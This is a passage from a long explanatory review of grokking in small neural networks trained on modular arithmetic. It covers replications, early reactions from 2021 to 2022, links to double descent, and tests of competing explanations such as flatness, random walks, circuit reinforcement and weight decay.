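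This test doesn't isolate the slingshots, because ε also changes how far each step moves the weights. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁷, a plausible size once the loss is very small, Adam with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ changes the weight by about 91% of the learning rate at each step. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it changes the weight by only 1%, so 500,000 steps move it about as far as 5,500 steps with the usual ε. The network may have failed because its weights had almost stopped changing.

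Other evidence suggests that slingshots are a side effect. Thilak and colleagues found that networks with suitable weight decay generalized about as well and much sooner, without the instability. Neel Nanda, who worked with Lieberum on modular addition, traced most of the spikes in their runs to 32-bit rounding, which set some examples' gradients to exactly zero, effectively removing them from the training set. Switching part of the calculation to 64-bit numbers removed the spikes in full-batch training, and the networks still grokked.

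It isn't clear when slingshots occur. *The slingshot helps with learning* reported no slingshots with plain Adam, which seems to contradict Thilak and colleagues. The long delay on division is better established than the explanation offered with it.

### Addition modulo 113 in one layer

Lieberum had also replicated grokking on modular subtraction, and found that a transformer with only one layer and no layer normalization was enough. Nanda and Lieberum used this simpler network in a study of addition modulo 113, which they posted in August 2022. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* describes a network with the same width and number of attention heads as OpenAI's, trained for 40,000 epochs on 30% of the 12,769 equations, or about 3,830. Each batch contained the whole training set, so an epoch was a single step. The optimizer was AdamW, with a weight decay of 1.

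The network memorized its training set in roughly the first 1,000 steps. Its performance on the held-out equations improved sharply between about steps 9,000 and 13,000. The researchers consistently saw the same pattern with other prime moduli and network designs, as long as they used some regularization.

Nanda also went beyond operation tables, training a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of five-digit numbers, written digit by digit. It grokked with only 700 training examples. There are about ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so the network couldn't have been filling in a few missing entries in a mostly complete table.

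Nanda had to search for the training set size of 700. With much more data the network generalized straight away, and with much less it only memorized. The success is less surprising than it sounds, because Nanda chose this size to produce a delay. Power and colleagues had also found long delays mostly near the smallest training set that allowed generalization.

A recent and unusually well-documented rerun uses nearly the same design. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* includes the settings, the exact split and a copy of the network from every hundredth epoch for two runs:

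| | Modulo 53 | Modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Training equations | 1,404 (50%) | 3,830 (30%) |
| Training accuracy passed 99% | Step 93 | Step 136 |
| Test accuracy passed 90% | Step 1,637 | Step 10,017 |
| Ratio of the two times | 18 | 74 |

According to 575-lab, the networks stayed near chance on the held-out equations for thousands of steps. Both runs used a random split of a symmetric table, so a network that had learned only that the order of the inputs doesn't matter would have scored about 50% in the first run and 30% in the second. These networks hadn't learned even that for much of the delay, so the flaw in Lieberum's early runs doesn't undermine every experiment on addition.

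The run modulo 53 uses the same task as Liu and colleagues' picture of numbers forming a circle. The delay appeared again, but when 575-lab drew the same kind of two-dimensional projection, the trained network's embeddings looked as disordered as random ones. The network had arranged the numbers in four circles at once, and the projection captured only 29% of the variation. Each circle became clear when 575-lab projected the embeddings onto that circle's plane.

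The longer run took 21 minutes on a data-centre GPU and would take about three hours on a CPU. At the GPU's speed, OpenAI's million-step division run would take almost nine hours, and probably longer because OpenAI's network was larger. These run times may be one reason replications tend to use weight decay and report shorter delays.

### Gradient descent without attention or weight decay

The replications above mainly used transformers and Adam-family optimizers. Gromov instead trained a network with two layers of weights and a squaring operation between them on 49% of the addition table modulo 97. Each step used plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with no weight decay, dropout or momentum.

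Gromov trained a network without attention, an adaptive optimizer, random batches or explicit regularization. The network first fitted the training set, and after a long delay its test accuracy suddenly rose, so grokking doesn't require any of these features. Gromov also found that regularization and adaptive optimizers made grokking happen sooner and with less data. Momentum seemed especially important for both effects.

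Gromov also replaced cross-entropy with squared error, which compares the network's 97 outputs with targets of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay in their own networks to the endless scaling up of scores under cross-entropy, and they eliminated the delay on addition modulo 113 with an optimizer designed to prevent this scaling. With squared error, a network already close to its targets would overshoot them if it doubled its outputs, so the delay in Gromov's network must have a different cause.

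The change of network also affected which operations were easy to learn. Gromov's network didn't fully learn x² + xy + y², but it reached about 97% test accuracy after training on 73% of the table. Furuta and colleagues' transformer scored only 74% after training on 70% of the table, little more than it could get from the symmetry between x and y.

### What recurs and what varies

| Replication | Operation | Network | Optimizer | Weight decay | Training fraction |
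|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thilak and colleagues | Division | Two-layer transformer | Adam | None | Several |
| Nanda and Lieberum | Addition mod 113 | One-layer transformer | AdamW, full batch | 1 | 30% |
| Gromov | Addition mod 97 | Two layers, no attention | Gradient descent, full batch | None | 49% |
| 575-lab | Addition mod 53 and 113 | One-layer transformer | AdamW, full batch | 1 | 50% and 30% |

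In all four replications, the network fitted its training set while still failing on held-out equations, and eventually answered nearly all of them correctly. In the first three, the test loss also rose before it fell. Gromov used squared error and still saw the loss peak just before test accuracy rose sharply, so the rise in loss isn't specific to cross-entropy.

The delay varied widely. 575-lab's network, trained on arithmetic modulo 53, took about 18 times as long to generalize as to fit its training data, while Thilak and colleagues' network took more than 300 times as long just to begin generalizing.

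The weights also behaved differently across the studies. In Thilak and colleagues' network, the weights of the last layer grew in bursts. In Nanda and Lieberum's, the total size of the weights fell, most quickly while the network was generalizing. In Gromov's, the weights started to grow when generalization began. An explanation that requires the weights to shrink, or to grow, therefore fits only some of these cases. Gromov concluded that the studies shared no clear characteristic of grokking except the late, steep rise in accuracy.

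The replications varied the tasks much less than the networks. The main experiments in the table all use modular arithmetic, and Tóth's and Lieberum's S5 runs used operations from the original paper's list. Nanda's five-digit addition is a different kind of problem, but it still has one exact rule and no noise in the answers. These replications are therefore strong evidence that late generalization happens on such problems, but only weak evidence about how common it is elsewhere.

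Even an exact copy of an experiment may not give the same result. 575-lab ran its experiment modulo 113 twice, with identical settings, random seed and training equations. One network ended with four circles and got every held-out equation right, while the other ended with five and got about 14 of the 8,939 wrong. 575-lab attributes this to the graphics chip, which can add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, small changes in the numerical environment reversed the outcome of some runs with the same seed. A replication can reproduce the shape of OpenAI's curve, but a single run that rises ten times sooner, or never rises, is weak evidence of a mistake.

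## Why the result surprised researchers in 2021 and 2022

The replications made a bug an unlikely explanation, but they don't show why people found late generalization so odd. The best evidence for that is what researchers wrote in 2021 and 2022, before grokking had its own literature. This small body of writing consists of the paper itself, a blog post, a few newsletters and essays, and some online discussions, mostly among people interested in AI safety. It shows what the writers expected, but not how common those expectations were, because readers who found the result unremarkable had little reason to write about it. Interviews and retrospectives from 2023 onwards are weaker evidence, since grokking was by then known for being surprising.

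### Four expectations

Many researchers took a flat validation curve to mean that learning had ended. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, describe a "long-held belief" that training shouldn't go on lowering the training error once the validation error has levelled off, for fear of overfitting. Beren Millidge applied the same expectation to grokking in January 2022, writing that standard statistical learning theory would predict "a dismal future of eternal overfitting". This slightly overstates what the theory predicts. By Millidge's own account, its guarantees cover only models with too little capacity to memorize their data, so it doesn't predict whether a network with 40 weights for every equation will generalize.

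According to a later account in Communications of the ACM, people had similarly believed that a network peaked after a recommended amount of training, then began to memorize and get worse. On the operation tables, networks memorized first and improved later. Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher who wasn't involved in the work, said in MIT Technology Review in 2024 that if a network can start to generalize this late, it's hard to be confident that any network has finished learning, because it may only need more time.

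A related expectation was that little would drive a network to change once it had fitted its training data. In February 2022 Quintin Pope asked why the network learned anything more after its training loss was near zero, instead of keeping its memorized solution. One reader of Pope's post found it hardly surprising that some machine learning algorithm could learn these tables, very surprising that such a small network could do it with weight decay or other regularization, and extremely surprising that it could do it without any. The division run had no weight decay, so it belongs in the last category.

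Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, answered part of Pope's question in the same discussion. If the network already gave every correct answer a probability of 1, the gradients would be zero and, without weight decay, the network would stop changing. Since it does change, its probabilities must be below 1. With cross-entropy loss, even a probability of 0.99 leaves a gradient of −0.01. This explains why the weights keep moving, but not why they move towards a rule for division.

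Shah had summarized the paper in a newsletter in 2021, and a reader there noticed a conflict with a theory of why networks generalize. On that theory, training a large network is roughly like drawing random weights again and again until some network fits the training data. Random weights favour simple functions, so the result tends to be simple and to generalize. The reader saw two possibilities:

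- If the rule behind the table is simpler than the memorized answers, random drawing should have found the rule first.
- If the rule isn't simpler, random drawing might hit on it eventually but would soon go back to memorizing.

The networks memorized the training data first and learned the rule later, which the theory had not predicted. Its defenders replied that people were taking it too literally. They said the theory was a first approximation and the operation tables were an unusual special case, with roughly one solution that generalizes well. That may be right, but it means the theory did not help predict the result on the one task where the result was so clear.

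The expectation that less data lowers accuracy, rather than lengthening training, is the least documented. Power and colleagues describe it as typical of supervised learning before reporting that their own networks behaved differently. Practical advice from before the discovery is also consistent with it. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2019) lists remedies for overfitting. The first is collecting more real data, which he calls just about the only guaranteed way to keep improving a well-configured network, and the list doesn't include longer training.

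Early readers mostly passed over this finding. Shah's summary correctly gives the increase in training time as 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed, but without comment. *Learning After Overfitting*, a 2022 article in the newsletter The Batch, misreported it, saying that training on 30% as many examples took roughly 45% more steps. The actual increase was far larger. On S5, training with a sixth less data took roughly 5 to 8 times as long.

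Researchers also expected late gains to be small. Power and colleagues write that practitioners are used to small improvements in validation accuracy after the validation loss stops falling. Karpathy's guide lists "leave it training" as its last tip, in a section on squeezing a little more out of a finished system. The tip before it is to combine several networks for about 2% more accuracy. The image classifier that Soudry and colleagues followed gained 0.2 percentage points late in training, while the division network gained nearly 99.

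The size of the effect stood out to one of the first people to write about it. On 30 May 2021, 23 days after the workshop, the blogger dmm (2021) called the division graph "quite striking" in *"double descent" and "grokking"*.

Some of the surprise was about speed. According to Shah's newsletter, the network goes from chance to perfect generalization "almost immediately". Pope pointed out in 2022 that this was an illusion caused by the logarithmic axis. Shah still found the speed striking, given how small the gradients must be once a network gets nearly every training example right. The point about gradients is a fair one about the mechanism, even though the division run had no sudden jump.

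### Earlier reports of late improvement

By 2017 there was already evidence against the belief about flat curves. Hoffer and colleagues trained image classifiers at a high learning rate and kept going while the training error fell and the validation error stayed level. When they lowered the learning rate, the validation error dropped sharply, and the final network was substantially better for the extra training. Training during the plateau had evidently changed the network in a useful way that the validation error didn't show.

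They had a theory of what it was. The distance between a network's weights and their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of steps:

distance from the starting weights ∝ log(number of steps)

By this formula, a network moves as far between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000 as it did in the first 1,000. Hoffer and colleagues argued that solutions that generalize well may lie far from the starting point, so reaching them takes many steps. They used this to explain why networks trained with large batches had generalized worse than those trained with small ones, since larger batches mean fewer updates in the same number of epochs. The gap disappeared when they gave the large-batch networks as many updates as the small-batch ones and adjusted the learning rate.

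This is the closest thing to a precedent in the earlier literature, but it differs from grokking in two ways. The classifiers were already far better than chance when they reached the plateau, and the improvement became visible only when the researchers lowered the learning rate. Power and colleagues never lowered the learning rate in their experiments, so this cannot explain why the division network began to generalize when it did.

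Karpathy's guide includes a story much like OpenAI's. He once accidentally left a model training over the winter break and found in January that it had become state of the art. He adds that people are often tempted to stop when the validation loss seems to level off, but that networks keep improving for an unintuitively long time. The same guide recommends early stopping, so in 2019 an experienced practitioner could hold both views without seeing a need to choose between them.

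The story is three lines long and doesn't include the task, the training curves or any score from before the holiday. A model that was the best in its field by January was probably already performing better than chance in December. The story supports the view that long training can improve results, but it isn't an observed case of grokking.

Gwern's *‘grokking (NN)’ directory* lists Karpathy's guide as related reading, along with *Knowledge Distillation* by Beyer and colleagues, which came out the month after the workshop. Beyer and colleagues trained "student" networks on the outputs of a "teacher" network for a very long time. In an online discussion, Gwern wasn't sure that this was an example of grokking. The students' curves looked as if they might stay flat for up to thousands of epochs and then rise sharply, but the students could have been improving steadily below the bottom of the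 graphs' axis. Gwern also wrote that no one had expected grokking, and knew of no predictions of it. This is one well-read person's impression, and finding an earlier prediction would refute it.

Researchers had trained networks on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks for years without noticing that generalization could come long after memorization. Power and colleagues' review of that work suggests two reasons. Most studies tested networks on longer inputs and trained them on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, which left no fixed training set to memorize first. Studies with limited data mostly reported a single score for each architecture or training method, which can't show a delay.

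The paper's novelty is clearest in comparison with a 2016 study by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which found that ordinary networks could fit completely arbitrary labels, yet generalized when the labels were meaningful. In that study, the data determined whether a network memorized or generalized. On the operation tables, a single network first memorized the correct labels and later generalized from the same labels, and the only difference was how long it had trained.

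### Was it double descent?

Some early readers connected grokking to double descent, a phenomenon they already knew. dmm presented grokking as a case of double descent, reasoning that if the few training examples determine the problem exactly, the model might find the exact solution and so score perfectly. The Batch also suggested that grokking might be the form double descent takes in small models. Shah admitted having no good theory of either, but offered a guess about grokking and thought something similar could explain double descent.

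Power and colleagues thought their result might be distinct from double descent, because the second fall in the loss came so long after the network had fitted its data and because accuracy never fell and then recovered. The delay is a weak reason, since more data or stronger weight decay can shrink it to almost nothing, and those experiments show no point where one phenomenon turns into the other.

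Test accuracy was not quite flat before its late rise, so the apparent suddenness of that rise is a weaker reason for surprise than it seems. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, repeated the division experiment and plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes small changes near zero visible. Test accuracy rose above chance early on, fell back, and much later climbed to the top. They say the same small bump is noticeable in OpenAI's graph.

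The bump begins because the network quickly learns that 0 divided by anything is 0. Of the 9,312 equations in the table, 96 have 0 on top, so learning this would raise accuracy from roughly 1% to 2%. The network then does worse than chance on the remaining equations as it memorizes. Davies and colleagues think this is because each answer occurs only once for a given divisor. If the network has memorized that some number divided by 3 is 34, then 34 is wrong for every other number divided by 3, but a network that favors familiar answers will keep choosing it.

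They fit both phenomena into one model. It treats a network as a set of patterns, each of which comes to handle more of the training examples over time. The share that pattern *i* gets right at time *t* follows an S-shaped curve:

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

Here γᵢ is the highest share the pattern can reach, bᵢ is the time when it reaches half that share, and αᵢ sets how steeply it rises. Three patterns are enough: a quick rule of thumb that generalizes; memorization, which is a little slower and doesn't generalize; and a slow pattern that generalizes and that training eventually favours.

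When a network learns a good rule of thumb early, its test accuracy rises, falls as memorization takes over, and rises again, which is called double descent. When the rule of thumb is almost useless and the pattern the network learns slowly is perfect, the first rise nearly disappears, and test accuracy stays flat for a long time before climbing to 100%. Rules of thumb work well on photographs, but "0 divided by anything is 0" covers 1% of the division table.

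Davies and colleagues also expected, based on their model, to see the same sequence as networks grew larger, not only as training continued. They trained transformers of different widths on division for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, test loss fell, rose around the point where the networks could fit the training set, and fell again.

Pope wasn't persuaded, and wrote in 2023 that larger networks are known to learn faster, which would explain the result on width. Pope also argued that saying a network learns different patterns at different speeds only restates what happened, like saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature. One of the paper's authors agreed with the first point but didn't think it contradicted the paper. The author replied to the second that going from "bricks fall" and "rocks fall" to "objects fall" is some progress.

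Both of them have a point. The model can produce either curve if its ceilings and speeds are chosen freely, so it shows that grokking and double descent could belong to one family, but not that they share a cause. It does refute the argument from accuracy, because a bump of one percentage point and a bump of ten differ only in size. The value of the comparison also depends on double descent, which is itself in dispute. According to MIT Technology Review, Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that double descent in larger models comes from measuring complexity by the number of parameters. Langosco told the magazine a few months later that there was still no consensus about grokking.

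### The case for finding it less interesting

Pope was very excited by the paper at first, but the 2023 reassessment called grokking "probably a not-particularly-important optimization artifact", with no special connection to the way deep learning generalizes. Pope's view changed because of evidence from Liu and colleagues that other settings, including smaller initial weights, could remove the delay. Pope concluded that grokking results from a moderately bad training setup, one bad enough that the network memorizes first but with some weak form of regularization that eventually corrects this. With a good setup, the network would generalize straight away, so Pope saw no reason for engineers to aim for grokking.

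Pope thought the name "grokking" suggested a flash of human understanding and encouraged people to read that into the curves. Pope preferred "eventual recovery from overfitting", and another participant had been using "delayed generalisation".

In another discussion, a reader of *Omnigrok* thought that grokking probably doesn't explain sudden improvements in large language models. These models usually pass over a huge dataset once or at most a few times, whereas the networks that grok go over a tiny one tens of thousands of times.

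Much of this is hard to dispute. Weight decay was deliberately switched off in the division run, and Liu and colleagues needed unusual settings to get a delay on MNIST. But one of Pope's experiments is less convincing. Pope reported preventing generalization altogether on modular arithmetic in a 30,000-step run with no weight decay, a low learning rate, the full training set at every step and 64-bit precision for the loss. A commenter objected that without explicit regularization a network might need a million steps or ten million to generalize. Pope answered that 30,000 had been enough with smaller batches or a higher learning rate. This shows that those settings speed up generalization, but it doesn't show that the other network would never have generalized. OpenAI's division network was still at chance after more than three times as many steps.

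Grokking can also be worth studying even if it isn't important in itself. Neel Nanda later reviewed *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the first write-up of his work with Lieberum, and called grokking a fortunate choice of problem. People already cared about it for other reasons, and a small network trained on a clean task was unusually easy to analyze.

A delay that depends on the settings still needs explaining. "A moderately bad setup" describes when grokking happens, but not why the network memorizes first, or why it then takes a thousand steps to generalize in one run and several hundred thousand in another. The OpenAI team had also chosen its usual settings with some care, tuning them on modular addition and S5, although it kept the learning rate constant for simplicity even though lowering it sometimes worked better. Even with those settings, which included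 weight decay, the S5 networks took longer and longer to generalize as the training set shrank.

Besides the delay, Power and colleagues thought the fact that their networks generalized at all required "a non-trivial explanation". The networks could memorize thousands of false equations along with the true ones, so they could get every training example right without learning a rule.

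## The first explanations and how they were tested

Within a year of the workshop, researchers had offered four explanations. Power and colleagues conjectured that noise in training drives a network towards flatter solutions, which generalize better. Rohin Shah suggested in the 2021 newsletter that a network wanders until it finds the one general solution. Beren Millidge described a random walk among all the solutions that fit the training data. Pope (2022) argued in *Hypothesis* that training strengthens general solutions more than memorized ones because more examples support the general ones.

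The four accounts lead to different expectations. The column on training data is mostly inference, because the original accounts hardly discuss it.

| Explanation | Less training data | Weight decay | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter solutions (Power and colleagues) | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Drives generalization |
| Random walk (Millidge) | Slower, because more solutions fit the data | Faster, because it narrows the search | Drives generalization |
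| Reinforcement (Pope) | Slower, because fewer examples support the general solution | Faster, because it wears down memorized answers | Faster, for the same reason |
| One general solution (Shah) | Slower, because a smaller set is easier to memorize and leaves smaller gradients | Faster only if it favours general solutions | Faster only if it favours general solutions |

Three of the accounts fit the main findings on training fraction and weight decay, so those experiments can't distinguish between them. Removing the noise is a better test.

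### Noise and flat solutions

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Noise in training comes mainly from small batches, since each batch gives a slightly different gradient from the full training set. This noise should push a network out of a sharp solution more easily than out of a flat one. Power and colleagues also knew of a large study of image classifiers in which measures of flatness were the best predictors of generalization.

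They tested the idea on S5. They trained networks that differed only in their random seed and stopped after a fixed number of steps, when about half had reached high validation accuracy. For each network, they then searched a small region around the final weights for the highest training loss. The method, from Nitish Keskar and colleagues, gives a score:

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss nearby − loss) / (1 + loss)

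The rank correlation between sharpness and validation accuracy was −0.795, so flatter networks tended to be more accurate. The p-value was below 0.000014, which implies a sample of about 20 networks.

The correlation is less informative than it looks, because only half the networks had generalized. If every network that had generalized were flatter than every network that had not, and flatness were unrelated to accuracy within each group, the rank correlation would still be about −0.75. The result may therefore mean little more than that networks are flatter once they have generalized.

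The correlation also can't show whether flatness allowed the networks to generalize or generalizing made them flatter. Smaller weights could have caused both. Power and colleagues called the investigation preliminary and the result suggestive.

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tracked the flatness of a transformer's solutions as it learned modular arithmetic from half of the table. The solutions stayed sharp while the transformer memorized and became much flatter only at about the time it began to generalize. They also trained image classifiers and language models with a penalty that favoured sharp solutions, and these networks generalized later. They concluded that flatness may be necessary for generalization.

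A weakness of their measure, which Harwani (2026) points out in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, is that it changes with a network's confidence. If a network gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over 96 wrong symbols, doubling its output weights changes no predictions but makes the network about 185 times flatter by this measure.

Harwani tested flatness as a cause, using a method called sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Harwani trained small transformers on modular addition, always with the full training set in each batch:

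| Training | Runs | Generalized | Final solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware, no weight decay | 180 | None | Flattest |
| Weight decay, with or without the sharpness-aware method | 200 | 99% | Sharper |

Flatness alone was evidently not enough to make a network generalize. In the 180 runs, the flattest networks were the ones that failed, which would not be expected if flatness were the main cause. Those networks might still have generalized with more training, since networks without weight decay can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

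When combined with weight decay, seeking flat solutions cut the number of epochs by a factor of up to four. Each step needs two gradient calculations instead of one, so total computation fell by at most about half.

For a simpler task, Harwani also constructed two networks that were equally flat by one standard measure. One used a separate neuron for each training example and failed on everything else, while the other shared its neurons among examples and generalized. With enough training examples, the second had smaller weights, so weight decay could favour it even though a preference for flatness could not. Wen, Li and Ma had already found in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) that for some two-layer networks, the flattest solutions include ones that don't generalize.

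### A random walk among solutions

Millidge's account, which he offered as speculative intuition, starts from the number of weights. A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data in infinitely many ways. If it has only a few extra weights, these solutions are isolated from one another, and training gets stuck at the first one it reaches. With enough extra weights, the solutions are connected. Training first takes the network to a more or less arbitrary solution, usually one that generalizes badly. Noise then moves it among the connected solutions until it happens to reach a region where it generalizes.

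Musat (2025) gives an example with only two weights in *The Geometry of Grokking*. The model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its one training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, such as 0 and 2 or 5 and −3, but only 1 and 1 give the right sum for every pair of numbers. On Millidge's account, noise would move the weights back and forth along the line of solutions until they came close to 1 and 1.

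Millidge thought weight decay shortened the search by keeping the weights near zero, where he assumed the general solutions were. His assumption holds in the example, because 1 and 1 have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit.

A random walk would also explain why the delay is so long, because it needs about a hundred times as many steps to get ten times as far from its starting point. *How to explain grokking* (2024) assumes that memorization and the later walk cover similar distances, and therefore predicts that generalization takes the square of the number of steps that memorization took. A network that memorizes in 1,000 steps should generalize after a million.

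Those numbers match OpenAI's division run, but the rule is less accurate for 575-lab's two networks. It predicts that they would generalize after about 8,600 and 18,500 steps, but they took about 1,600 and 10,000. The rule leaves out weight decay, which both networks used and which can change the delay more than a hundredfold.

The more serious problem is that networks generalize late even without this noise. When every batch contains the whole training set, the gradient is exact apart from rounding, so a random walk driven by batch noise should stop. Nanda and Lieberum's transformer still grokked under these conditions, and so did Gromov's network, even without weight decay. In the original S5 comparison, full-batch Adam also produced some generalization when the training set was large. Noise can help a network generalize, but it can't be the general cause of late generalization.

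Millidge also assumed that the gradient is zero once the network fits its data, which isn't generally true with cross-entropy.

The path of the weights doesn't look like a pure random walk either. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, recorded the attention weights of transformers as they learned modular operations. A single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation in the weights' path. Even a long random walk in very many dimensions has about 61% of its variation along one direction, but the networks that grokked were 5 to 20 standard deviations above Xu's random-walk baseline. Those networks had weight decay, so the result doesn't rule out a more random path without it.

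### Millidge's addendum

Millidge's first account did not explain why networks that have generalized rarely go back to memorizing, even though a random walk could leave a good region as easily as enter it. In 2023 he proposed two reasons.

The first is that noise may push the network towards flat regions. A random nudge off a sharply curved part of the solution set raises the loss a lot, and the correction can leave the network some distance from where it began. In a flat region, the same nudge barely changes the loss, so the network stays roughly where it was. Over many steps, the network would drift out of sharp regions and settle in flat ones. This makes Millidge's account similar to the conjecture by Power and colleagues, and Harwani's flat networks that never generalized are a problem for both.

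The second reason is volume. If flat, general solutions take up most of the solution set, a network wandering at random will spend most of its time among them. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes some evidence for this from Zhang and colleagues, who compared grokking to the slow settling of glass and found that general solutions occupy a much larger volume than memorizing ones. Volume could explain where a random walk ends up, but not why a network without noise reaches a general solution.

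Millidge observed that networks rarely lose the ability to generalize, but they can if they continue training on too small a dataset. This could be consistent with the volume argument if general solutions make up a smaller share of the total when there are fewer examples to fit, but he didn't discuss that case.

### Gradual reinforcement or a sudden find

Pope explained grokking in terms of circuits, parts of a network that each carry out some computation. A circuit that has memorized one equation is reinforced only by updates for that equation, and updates for other equations may damage it. A circuit that works for a thousand equations is reinforced by all of them. Memorizing circuits form first because they are easier to learn, but the general ones keep getting stronger relative to them.

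Pope called a circuit "general" if it answered many training examples, whether or not it worked on new ones. Pope thought small circuits would merge into larger ones, some of which would be partly right. In multiplication modulo 97, for example, ordinary multiplication gives the right answer whenever the product is below 97. It works for 8 × 12 = 96 but not for 9 × 11 = 99, where the answer should be 2. A network halfway through this process might combine several such partial rules.

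This account can accommodate full-batch training. Every equation contributes to every update, so a circuit that works for all 4,656 training equations in the division run still gets support from 4,656 times as many examples as a circuit that works for only one. Pope thought that something still had to disrupt the memorizing circuits, and suggested that badly sized updates might do so when there was no batch noise or weight decay. This makes the account hard to refute, because no practical optimizer chooses perfect step sizes.

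A commenter objected that a network might be unable to switch methods without doing worse along the way, just as small crystals in a metal may never merge even when merging would lower their energy. Another replied that a large network could hold both methods at once, strengthening one as it weakened the other. Doshi and colleagues later gave the second view some support when they found memorized exceptions and a general rule in largely separate neurons of the same network.

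Shah's account gives the general solution a more sudden role:

1. Memorizing every answer with near certainty requires a very complicated function, so the network stops short, at a probability of perhaps 0.95 for each correct answer.
2. The remaining gradients are small, and they move the network more or less at random.
3. When the network comes across the general solution, which is much simpler, it quickly raises the probabilities to 0.99 and then hardly moves.

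Shah argued that the small gradients left after memorization would make even a sudden discovery look slow. This part of the argument is doubtful for OpenAI's networks, because the size of Adam's updates depends little on the size of the gradients.

Shah thought Pope's gradual process probably did describe most neural networks. But most networks don't grok, so he wanted an explanation of grokking that wouldn't apply to them. An operation table might be unusual in having nothing useful between memorizing the answers and learning the exact rule. But Shah noted that this account seemed to imply that making a network larger would mainly help it memorize, whereas he expected larger networks to generalize better.

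Pope had two pieces of evidence that the change was gradual. Validation accuracy in the division run took most of the run to climb. In someone else's rerun, the validation loss started to fall at about step 13,000, but the lowest values of the training loss didn't start to fall until about step 23,000. Between those steps, whatever was improving the network's answers to new equations was not yet improving its fit to the training equations. Shah accepted that his account had not predicted this, and said it was mainly meant to explain what happened after about step 40,000.

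Pope also thought the spikes in the same curves were moments when several circuits merged into one. This explanation now looks less likely, because Nanda traced most of the spikes in his own runs to rounding.

A recent experiment shows more clearly that a network can improve gradually while its training loss barely changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks without attention on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network answered all its training examples correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

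They also checked whether the signals inside each network were useful before its answers improved. At intervals, they fitted a separate set of output weights to those signals, using only the training equations. These outputs reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The network had therefore learned much of what it needed before its answers improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it found the solution suddenly. The experiment used an unusual optimizer whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so it shows that gradual improvement is possible, not that OpenAI's networks improved in the same way. It also doesn't show that Pope was right about the cause.

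### Raising the learning rate

Shah proposed a test in the comments on Pope's post. If the network has already found the general solution and only small gradients are slowing it down, raising the learning rate a hundredfold should make the rest of the process about a hundred times as fast. Shah thought Pope's account didn't predict this, because the circuits would still have to merge one after another.

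Tom Lieberum tried it on three tasks, and Pope ran a version too.

| Experiment | Increase in learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum, addition | 10 times | Finished generalizing in about 150 steps instead of 1,700 |
| Lieberum, addition | 100 times | Accuracy collapsed |
| Lieberum, S5 | Several | Never helped |
| Lieberum, division | Small | Helped, but so did a higher rate from the start |
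| Lieberum, division | 5 times | Destroyed the progress made so far, though the same rate worked very well from the start |
| Lieberum, division | 10 times | Failed, as it did from the start |
| Pope | 10 times, after step 1,000 | Did not fully generalize |
| Pope | 50 times, after step 1,000 | Generalized sooner |

Shah at first called the result on addition relatively strong evidence for his view. In Pope's runs, however, training accuracy plummeted as soon as the learning rate went up, and it took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover, compared with about 400 to reach its peak the first time. The higher rate had apparently disrupted what the network had learned and made it learn again, rather than speeding up a process already under way. Shah called this a hit to his story. After the results on S5 and division, he concluded, "no, you can't just 10x the learning rate once grokking starts."

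The one clear success is also questionable. Lieberum counted generalization on addition from step 300, so the model spent some of the 1,700 steps learning that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, a shortcut that his random split allowed.

Even consistent results might not have decided between the two accounts. Pope didn't see why faster learning would favour either one, since the training loss still had to fall about a thousandfold after memorization and a higher learning rate could speed that up either way. With AdamW, a higher learning rate also speeds up weight decay, so if Lieberum's networks used weight decay, they might have generalized sooner for that reason alone. The test counted against Shah's specific prediction but gave little support to Pope's alternative.

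### How the ideas stand in 2026

Later work kept Millidge's idea that a network moves among solutions that fit the data, but attributed the movement to weight decay rather than noise. Musat proved that with squared error, very small steps and very weak weight decay, a network that has memorized its data stays close to the set of perfect solutions and moves along it in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest. In the two-weight example, training quickly brings the weights to about 0 and 2, then slowly moves them to 1 and 1. In small networks learning modular addition, the actual updates matched the predicted direction best while the networks were generalizing.

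This version also predicts that doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay halves the delay, a rule that Pracher and colleagues' networks roughly followed. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived the rule mathematically and found that a network learning addition modulo 17 followed it almost exactly, though he tested only one seed. Each batch contained the whole training set, so batch noise played no part. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) likewise derives the time to generalization from the steady pull of weight decay, and uses full-batch training to exclude batch noise. But Kim notes that his theory doesn't cover grokking without weight decay, as in OpenAI's division run.

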